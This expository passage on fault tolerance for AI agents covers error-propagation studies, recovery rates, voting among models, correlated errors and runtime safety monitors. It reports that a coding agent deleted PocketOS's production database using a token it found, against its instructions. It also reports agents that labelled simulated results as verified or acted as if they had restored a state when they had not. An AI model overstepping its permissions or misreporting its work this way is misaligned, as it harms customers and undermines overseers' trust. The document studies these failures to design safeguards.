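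The evidence for this view is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context, and experiments that changed models' decisions by altering 5 to 10 percent of tokens. They describe their argument as a synthesis because nobody has measured k and the two error rates together. They leave the link between tokens and agents' steps to future work.

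Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which tests agents on sales tax, points out that one wrong classification can bias every later decision about the same sale. Multiplying the success rates of the steps can then underestimate or overestimate the success rate of the whole run. If one task in ten is so hard that each step fails 10 percent of the time, and the other nine cause no errors, the average error rate is again 1 percent, but 90 percent of the runs need no repair.

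### Where errors enter and how they spread

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They started from the earliest fault that an annotator could link to each failure. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another 67 percent of the run.

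Wrong decisions made with adequate information were the largest group of faults, at 42 percent. In another 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. Misread or dropped observations accounted for 11 percent. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents then kept using the wrong belief or plan, often passing it to another agent that acted on it.

In 68 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. The agents did not act on it in 60 of those runs (88 percent). They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

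Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state, though four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared state, which restoring the agent's own state wouldn't fix. Something also has to trigger the restore. For only one run, the annotator listed saved copies among the controls that would have detected and reached the fault, presumably because a saved copy doesn't indicate when to restore it.

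In 34 runs, the annotator recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. In the other 61, it found only one fault. If those judgements are right, a single fault was enough to cause nearly two thirds of the failures.

A language model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the annotation behind these figures, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how closely human annotators would agree with it. The sample also contains only failures. It leaves out any agent that noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and finished the task, so it can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

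Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found that failures started similarly early in command-line coding agents. Across 1,184 failed runs, the median length was 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. Two people checked every label in each failed run. This early position fits the idea of a few decisive choices but is weak evidence for that idea, because the study looked for one decisive error per failure and agents often continued long after making it.

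In one run, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The wrong folder was a latent fault until step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project's history and got its first error message.

Giving parts of the task to short-lived helper agents can contain such errors. When a helper finishes, its working record disappears, along with any error that did not get into its summary. The main agent keeps its record for the whole task, but if 20 helpers each summarize 20 findings, it reads 20 summaries instead of 400 findings and has fewer chances to pick up an error.

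However, summaries leave things out. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that adding one layer of helpers preserves only about 54 percent of the findings a single agent would keep. The estimate includes both losses in summaries and misunderstood instructions, which affect about one handover in 16. It relies partly on how often research agents mentioned a search result in their next message, so the true loss may differ. Even a single omission can be dangerous if the missing finding is a patient's allergy.

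### How often agents recover

Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs and found that 71 percent contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. If every failed run also contained an error, about 27 percent of the runs with errors still succeeded. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

Visible signs of error appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. The agent responded to at least one such sign in 92 percent of the successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37 percent of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took 12. In failed runs, the agent had a median of one step after the decisive error to correct it. Zhao and colleagues inferred that recovery had become impossible because none occurred later, which doesn't prove that it was.

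In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted individual errors by agents. Without outside help, agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8 percent) in desktop computer tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8 percent) in web tasks. The median repair took two or three steps, though one took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6 percent of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9 percent.

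At the desktop repair rate of 54.8 percent, instead of 90 percent, the 100-step agent has a 64 percent chance of finishing without a lasting error. At the web rate, the chance is 51 percent. In runs with errors, agents completed 60 percent of the tasks when they repaired every error. They completed 18 percent when they repaired only some, about the same as the 21 percent they completed when they repaired none.

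Outside help can raise agents' recovery rate. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that watches coding agents and sends them corrections. Agents recovered in 90.93 percent of runs that needed one correction and 79.07 percent of those that needed several. A language model counted an agent as recovered if the same misbehaviour did not return after the correction, which is an easier test to pass than completing the task.

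These studies observed errors that arose naturally. The experiment closest to injecting a step fault is in *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took successful runs by computer-use agents, which operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, and led the agents off course from a chosen point. They tested whether an agent could return to that point. To count as a return, the screen had to match, and replaying the rest of the original actions had to complete the task. The replay matters because an agent may have changed a setting that isn't visible on the screen.

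Agents rarely restored the earlier state unless told to. The best open model did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases on average. Explicit instructions to do so raised the success rate by an average of about 18 percentage points across the agents. These rates are not comparable with Duan and colleagues' figures, because an agent can also recover by finding another route to the goal.

Attempts at recovery can also do damage. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery procedure to whole tasks, the success rate rose from 70.3 to 71.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 54.9 to 51.6 percent for EvoCUA-32B, which was poor at restoring earlier states. They ran each setting only twice, so both changes could be due to chance. In some cases, though, an agent acted as if it had restored the earlier state when it hadn't.

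Some wrong steps end the run, so the agent has no chance to recover. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), hardware faults made one Qwen model repeat a single token until it reached its output limit. This happened in 11.3 percent of the runs with a fault. The model never recovered, because the test software ended any run whose latest turn contained no valid action. Software that discarded the turn and prompted the model again might have saved some of these runs.

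### Voting on every step

A system can try to stop an agent's error from taking effect instead of waiting for the agent to repair it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

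The system made separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the first two answers were A and B, for example, three more votes for A would settle the step at 4 to 1.

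Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one step in 970,000 is wrong. Raising k by one makes an error 99 times less likely. The table shows the resulting chance that every move in the 20-disk puzzle is right.

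| Lead required | Each answer right 99% of the time | Each answer right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The system completed the puzzle without error. The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000, so without voting it would have made about a thousand mistakes.

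The errors were not entirely independent. Most steps needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds, and a few had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them led to more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

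As with the vote over documents, a three-vote lead guarantees that one wrong answer can't decide a step if the other answers are right. This guarantee doesn't cover the program that counts the votes or the strategy that every call receives.

The method depends on small steps whose answers a program can compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into steps and the strategy, and they left tasks that require new ideas for future work. In more than half of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule. If the plan is bad, voting on each later step would make the agent follow it reliably but would not correct it. Voting can also fail if the calls share an error, as any copies of a model can.

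### Steps that nothing later can repair

Error recovery doesn't help with mistakes in irreversible actions. Suppose five of the agent's 100 steps are deletions or payments that nobody can undo. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent, even if every error on the other 95 steps is repaired.

For single-fault safety, these five steps usually matter more than the rest. A wrong search or a badly written draft usually only makes the agent fail at its task, whereas deleting a company's only customer records belongs in H as soon as it happens. High recovery rates are therefore mainly evidence that an agent is useful. They support a safety claim only if the error does no unacceptable harm before the repair.

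Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state doesn't undo its effects on the world either. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments, because its restored record no longer contains them. Their sample can't show how common such harm is, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a system shared with anybody else.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system that carries it out. Deleting a file is easy to undo if the computer moves the file to a recycle bin, but permanent if the computer erases it at once. A designer can therefore make a wrong step less dangerous without improving the model.

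### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. Its production database, which those customers relied on, was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, later published another that agrees with Crane's on the central event.

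In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that a coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran in Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It tried to fix a mismatch in login details by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file and sent Railway one deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

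The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its decision, but nobody disputes the deletion request or its effect.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported. The recovery came too late for the Saturday bookings, so some of the harm was irreversible.

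The two accounts differ on the safeguards. Crane writes that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, and that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway also had backups at another site, though the deletion made them look unavailable. Abdelwahab adds that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Both agree that this token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses, had far more power than that purpose required.

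Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately. The broad token and the immediate deletion were systematic faults already present in the system, and one wrong step was enough to turn them into a failure. If the backups were on the same volume as the data, they were exposed to the same cause of failure, like the pump's limiter on its shared power supply.

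Several changes could have prevented the loss or reduced it.

| Safeguard | Likely effect in this case | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent | None, since they were already in place | The model following them |
| A token limited to the staging environment | Railway refuses to delete the production volume | No broader token within the agent's reach |
| Staging the change for review | The deletion waits until somebody approves it | A reviewer who recognizes the volume, and no way around the review |
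| Confirmation by text message or email | The deletion waits for a person's reply | The agent having no access to those messages |
| A 48-hour delay | PocketOS cancels the deletion | Somebody noticing in time, and the agent being unable to shorten the delay |
| Recent backups stored elsewhere | The deletion goes ahead, but PocketOS loses little data | Regular tests that the backups work |

Crane also suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name. This could stop a person who clicks too quickly, but an agent can type the name as easily as it can send the request.

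Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Abdelwahab writes that the same problem can't happen again, which is plausible if somebody notices the deletion at once, as Crane did. But a mistaken deletion of a rarely used archive could go unnoticed for longer than 48 hours. The pending deletion would then be a latent fault, and the delay would protect the data only if somebody checked the list of pending deletions at least every two days.

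Some actions can't wait. A pump has to deliver a drug when the patient needs it, and nobody can take the drug back afterwards, so the flow limiter caps the rate instead. A company could similarly let an agent make payments of up to 50 dollars without approval. One wrong payment would cost at most 50 dollars, but a single step fault, such as a false belief about whom to pay, might lead the agent to make 100 such payments, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

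## Copies, ensembles and errors made in common

Spending limits and delays reduce the harm a wrong action can do, while redundancy aims to prevent the wrong action. Several components do the same job, and the system acts on the result that most of them give. This works well only if the components fail on different occasions.

### Three modules and a majority vote

In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules perform the same calculation, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them produce. A guide from IEEE, the engineering society, explains that if one module fails, the two working modules outvote it, so the fault doesn't affect the output. According to course notes from Florida State University, the main weakness is that two modules that fail in the same way outvote the one that works.

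The formula for a vote among three unreliable signals applies here too. If each module fails 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two fail together with probability

3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.7 percent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each module's failures come from an event that disables all three. That event happens 1 percent of the time, and voting cannot help when it does. The remaining failures are still independent, and two or more of them coincide about 0.5 percent of the time, so the vote fails about 1.5 percent of the time in total.

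| Number of modules | All failures independent | A fifth of failures common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.001% |

Extra modules reduce only the independent part, so the failure rate never falls below 1 percent.

The benefit of redundancy also depends on repair. University of Houston-Clear Lake's *N-Modular Redundancy*, another set of course notes, shows that without repair, three modules with a vote keep working for a shorter time on average than one module alone. Suppose a module lasts 12 years on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment. With three modules, the first fails after 4 years on average and the second 6 years later, so the system lasts 10 years on average. The three modules are still more reliable early on, with a 1.8 percent chance of system failure in the first year, compared with 8 percent for one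 module. If the voter hides the first failure without reporting it, that failure becomes a latent fault, and nobody will know to replace the module while the other two still work.

### Copies of one model

A designer could run identical copies of the pump's dosing network on three chips and set the dose by majority vote. If a weight flips on one chip, the other two copies still agree, so the vote gives the fault-free output for every input. The arrangement therefore meets the relative version of the single-fault requirement for any fault inside one copy.

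Comparing copies works only if healthy copies give exactly the same result. The ByteDance team found when comparing GPUs that this requires calculations to run in the same order every time. Copies of a language model must also choose their tokens in the same way.

Because the copies agree exactly, voting among them cannot catch learned errors. If the network wrongly commands 25 millilitres an hour for an unusual patient, all three copies command it, and the vote is unanimous. The same happens if all three load their weights from one damaged file.

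When the copies choose tokens at random, their answers differ but their errors are similar. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the errors always coincide. The correlation was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for answers from different models of similar accuracy.

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question more than half the time, taking a majority vote among repeated samples makes that error more likely. For example, if the model gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a vote among three independent samples gives it 65 percent of the time.

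### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the problem of shared design faults long before language models. As a remedy, they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the method's assumption that programs developed independently also fail independently.

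Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random test cases. Individually the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends it.

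*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of the students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests, the same entry requirement as in 1986.

On the million main tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs in different languages and from different agent systems still failed together, and many pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

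Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) covers them all. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly determine that the points don't fit.

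Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups had no failures.

The published totals fit exactly if 18 programs shared a mistake that appeared on 419 inputs and two others shared one that appeared on 10. A group would then fail whenever it contained two programs with the same mistake, which gives 5,406 groups for the first mistake and 46 for the second. The sum, 5,452, is the number of groups that failed. Voting would not help a group with two of the 18 programs, because the group would fail on all 419 inputs, just as one of those programs would alone.

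If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs instead of 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of the individual failures. Without that program, the average would have fallen only from about 173 to 123.

Two studies from July 2026 tested more kinds of program. In one, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 programming problems. They counted a program as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 88 percent to 90 percent, and voting among five raised it to 91 percent. These gains were 43 and 44 percent of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

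The share fell below 30 percent when one model wrote all the programs in a group, and changing only the prompt made little difference. Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value, where a designer most needs a backup. The best pair of models reached 97 percent, but the stronger model in that pair reached 98 percent alone.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail. Such a pair suits a protective function that either program can perform alone, such as closing the pump's clamp. The researchers combined model-written programs with human-written ones from before language models were common.

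On one task, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, pairing two human-written programs reduced failures by a factor of 212, pairing two model-written programs by 119, and pairing one of each by 407. In some comparisons on another task, mixed pairs did better than they would have if the two programs' failures were independent, because inputs that were hard for one source were easier for the other. But the three tasks were small, and factors this large can depend on a handful of remaining faults.

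Testing can't show that failures are independent at the reliability levels that aviation needs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about programs written by people, and the argument also holds for programs written by agents. Under the statistical bound used for sampled hardware faults, a group would have to pass about 3 billion tests without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

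### Questions that every model gets wrong

Many systems use several models and return one model's answer to each question. They may take a vote, send each question to the model that seems most suitable, or ask a stronger model when a weaker one is unsure. If every model would get a question wrong, the system will too. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 minus the share of such questions, called the all-wrong rate.

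Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. On competition mathematics, all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 questions wrong, or 5.2 percent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Choosing a correct model for every question that had one would have scored 94.8 percent, compared with 83.6 percent for the best single model.

Real selection methods fall far short of this limit. On an easier mix of tests, Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and none achieved a meaningful part of the possible gain. One was a language model given a description of every model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time.

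Researchers usually report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. The all-wrong rate can't be worked out from this average, as an invented example shows. Two groups of three models answer four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Models 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Model 2 | Models 1 and 3 |
| 3 | Model 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
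| 4 | All three | None |

In both groups, every model misses two of the four questions and every pair of models shares one miss, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But the all-wrong rate is 25 percent in group A and zero in group B. A low all-wrong rate doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. For every question, at least one model in group B is right, yet the group's majority vote is right only on question 4. Group A's majority vote is right on three of the four questions.

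With real models, pairwise correlations underestimate how often all the models are wrong together. Chen calculated an expected all-wrong rate of 2.1 percent from the pairwise correlations in mathematics. A calculation that treated every pair separately gave 2.3 percent. The observed rate was about two and a half times as high, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4 times. The gap grew as the group got larger.

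Chen attributes this to a small share of questions that every model gets wrong, like the 1 percent of common failures in the first table. As a group grows, the chance that all its members fail independently shrinks towards zero, but the share of these questions stays the same. They barely affect a pairwise average because they are far outnumbered by the ordinary errors that two models happen to share.

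The format of the questions also affects how often all the models fail together. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then asked 79 such questions without the answer options, and on 10 of them (12.7 percent) every model was wrong. When there are only a few options, at least one of dozens of models will often guess correctly, which can hide the fact that none of them can really answer the question. An agent that has to write a command or work out a dose gets no such options, so multiple-choice results probably make a group of models look safer than it is.

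### Agreement on the wrong answer

A group of models can be wrong and still be safe if its members give different wrong answers. If three models each recommend a different dose, the disagreement can trigger an alarm and a call to a nurse, but if two of them recommend the same wrong dose, that dose wins the vote. Safety therefore depends mainly on how often the models make the same mistake.

Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

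Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every member of a group with a better model may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors harder to outvote. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this pattern, because good models that gave the true answer would all be marked wrong.

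A legal test from October 2026 shows how shared errors affect a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak performance to shared errors, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Unequal ability also contributed, because the models' scores ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent and a simple vote counts the weakest model as much as the strongest. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75 percent, by almost 10 points. A vote among fifteen models of that average ability with independent errors would have reached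 about 98 percent.

Of the five questions that every model missed, one required a document that the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. An all-wrong rate can therefore partly reflect faults in the test, and anyone who uses it as evidence about safety should read the questions behind it. Chen's mathematics result includes only 17 such questions, so a few bad ones would change the rate noticeably.

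### Choosing models that differ

The obvious response is to choose models that make different mistakes, but difference helps only if the models are also accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for two models. If one errs on a share p of the questions, the other on a share q, and their errors have correlation r, then they err together on a share

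pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose a model and its partner each err on 20 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, they would both err on 4 percent. With an error correlation of 0.36, they would both err on 9.8 percent, and with 0.26, on 8.2 percent. But if the partner with the lower correlation errs on 25 percent of questions instead of 20, the shared error rate rises to 9.5 percent, and the benefit of choosing that partner almost disappears.

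Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's activations and decide whether the model treated a claim as true. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent against 8.4. The fact that a second model comes from a different maker is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the first one's errors.

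Chen's results on voting support the same conclusion. Across all 455 groups of three that can be formed from 15 models, a vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier mix. Among models of similar accuracy on the hard test, a vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 points. This advantage was smaller and statistically uncertain in mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike.

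Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models without first testing them on the task. In September 2026 they reported results for 38 models that had answered 100 open-ended prompts. Their measure starts from how well a compression program can shorten two answers together. If the answers take up 400 and 500 bytes when compressed separately and 650 when compressed together, their distance is

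(650 − 400) / 500 = 0.5.

If the answers had nothing in common, they would need about 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1. If they were identical, it would be close to 0. Tieman and Markou then repeated the calculation with the characters of each answer shuffled, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled version could explain. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their answers, separately from length and the choice of letters.

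They scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. On ten tests with fixed answers, majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally able models. The diverse groups also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

The reduction is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.35 to 2.17 fewer wrong answers per 100. Requiring four of the five models to agree made the diverse groups answer less often, but no more accurately when they did answer. Answering less often is useful only where the system can safely decline.

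Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain is modest partly because current models differ so little, even across 20 providers. They did not test agents, which may pass errors to one another through messages and shared files. Removing one wrong answer in ten is worthwhile for a service that handles millions of questions. But most of the shared errors remain, so this improvement can't support a claim that the group is safe under a fault all its members have learned.

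### Which faults a vote masks

Using different models instead of identical copies adds some protection but gives up some protection against hardware faults. Suppose three different models vote, and each is right on 95 percent of questions, with independent errors. On 86 percent of questions all three are right, and a hardware fault in one of them can't change the result. On another 13.5 percent, exactly two are right, and a fault in either of those two can give the wrong answer a majority. With identical copies, a fault in one can't change the result, because the two healthy copies always agree.

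| Single fault | Three copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault in one member | Masked on every input | Masked if the other two are right |
| Mistake that only one model has learned | Not masked, since all copies have it | Masked if the other two are right |
| Mistake that all the models have learned | Not masked | Not masked |
| False document or sensor reading that all members receive | Not masked | Masked only if at least two members reject it |
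| Fault in a single voter | Not masked | Not masked |

A designer who wants both kinds of protection could run three copies of each of three models. The system would vote among the copies of each model, then among the three results. It would need nine machines, and an error that all three models have learned would still pass both votes.

Giving the members different inputs helps with the fourth row of the table, as in the vote over separate documents. For an agent, the vote also has to come before the action. If three copies each send a payment request and the system compares the receipts afterwards, the customer may already have paid three times.

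### When the voter fails

The arithmetic at the start of this section left out the chance that the voter fails. According to the IEEE guide, a hardware voter fails much less often than the modules it protects because its circuit is far simpler. Designers can also use more than one voter. In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk analyzed a computer with three voting circuits between stages, so that the failure of one voter need not stop the computer.

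The copies of the result still have to be combined into one output, because the pump has one motor and a bank needs one payment instruction. As in von Neumann's circuits, nothing corrects the component that produces the final output, so that component must either be dependable enough to leave off the fault list or have its own protection.

Voters for language models are often complex. Comparing two numbers takes a few lines of code, but deciding whether two paragraphs recommend the same treatment takes some understanding of medicine. If another language model makes that decision, the voter may be as unreliable as the members. With three independent members that each fail 5 percent of the time, a voter that also gives a wrong result 5 percent of the time brings the total failure rate to 5.7 percent, which is worse than using one member alone.

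The voter for three dosing networks can be much simpler, because each network produces a single number. A small circuit can pass on the middle of the three commanded rates. The pump still needs its separately powered flow limiter in case that circuit sticks at a high value or all three networks command too high a rate.

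## Monitors, fallbacks and what safety standards ask

The pump's flow limiter still works when all the dosing networks share an error, because it only measures the flow. The Simplex architecture builds on the same idea. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, traces this architecture to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The general term for such designs is runtime assurance.

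The simple controller doesn't have to do the complex one's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. A system in service on F-16 fighters is an example, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Its only function is to pull the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

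### One control cycle

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The robot repeats the following cycle every 50 milliseconds:

1. The main controller proposes a speed and a turning rate.
2. The monitor predicts where this command would take the robot.
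3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could bring the robot back from there without leaving the 1-metre limit.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the command. If not, the fallback takes over until the robot is close to its path again.

Checking only the robot's present position would not be enough. A robot 0.9 metres from the path and heading outwards at full speed is still within the limit, but no controller can turn it in time. If the robot carries out only commands that lead to a recoverable position, the fallback can always bring it back, whatever the main controller proposes next. The designer can therefore treat the main controller as a Byzantine component.

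Finding the recoverable positions takes far longer than 50 milliseconds, so Jäger and colleagues did it in advance. Their program divided the possible distances and headings into small cells and kept the cells from which every possible path led back safely. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. On the road, the monitor only looks up the right cells, which took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

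A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller, but it may have to solve a hard optimization problem in every cycle. Near the edge of the safe region, it can also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out motors.

Detection and response must both finish before harm occurs. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its learned driving system misses a stationary obstacle. The monitor's laser scanner scans twice a second, so up to half a second may pass before the next scan. Processing takes another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. The car covers 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds and about another 33 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. Detection must therefore be guaranteed from about 49 metres away. If it is guaranteed only from 30 metres, the car must not exceed about 53 km/h.

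The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* finds obstacles from the geometry of laser scans. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain, so the layer limits the car's speed.

### Results on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues first tested their system in 4,000 simulated runs, in which they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. But the simulation used the same equations of motion as the proof, and those equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays.

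The next table adds up their results from injecting steering faults on the physical robot, with three fallback setups on three curves.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Times the fallback took over | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

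The proof holds only for a robot that moves as the equations describe. Looking further ahead compensated for the difference between the robot's actual motion and the equations, but only a test supports the 0.75-second setting. With no violations in 70 interventions, the usual statistical bound still allows a violation rate of up to about 4 percent. A longer look-ahead also makes the fallback take over earlier, which restricts the main controller more.

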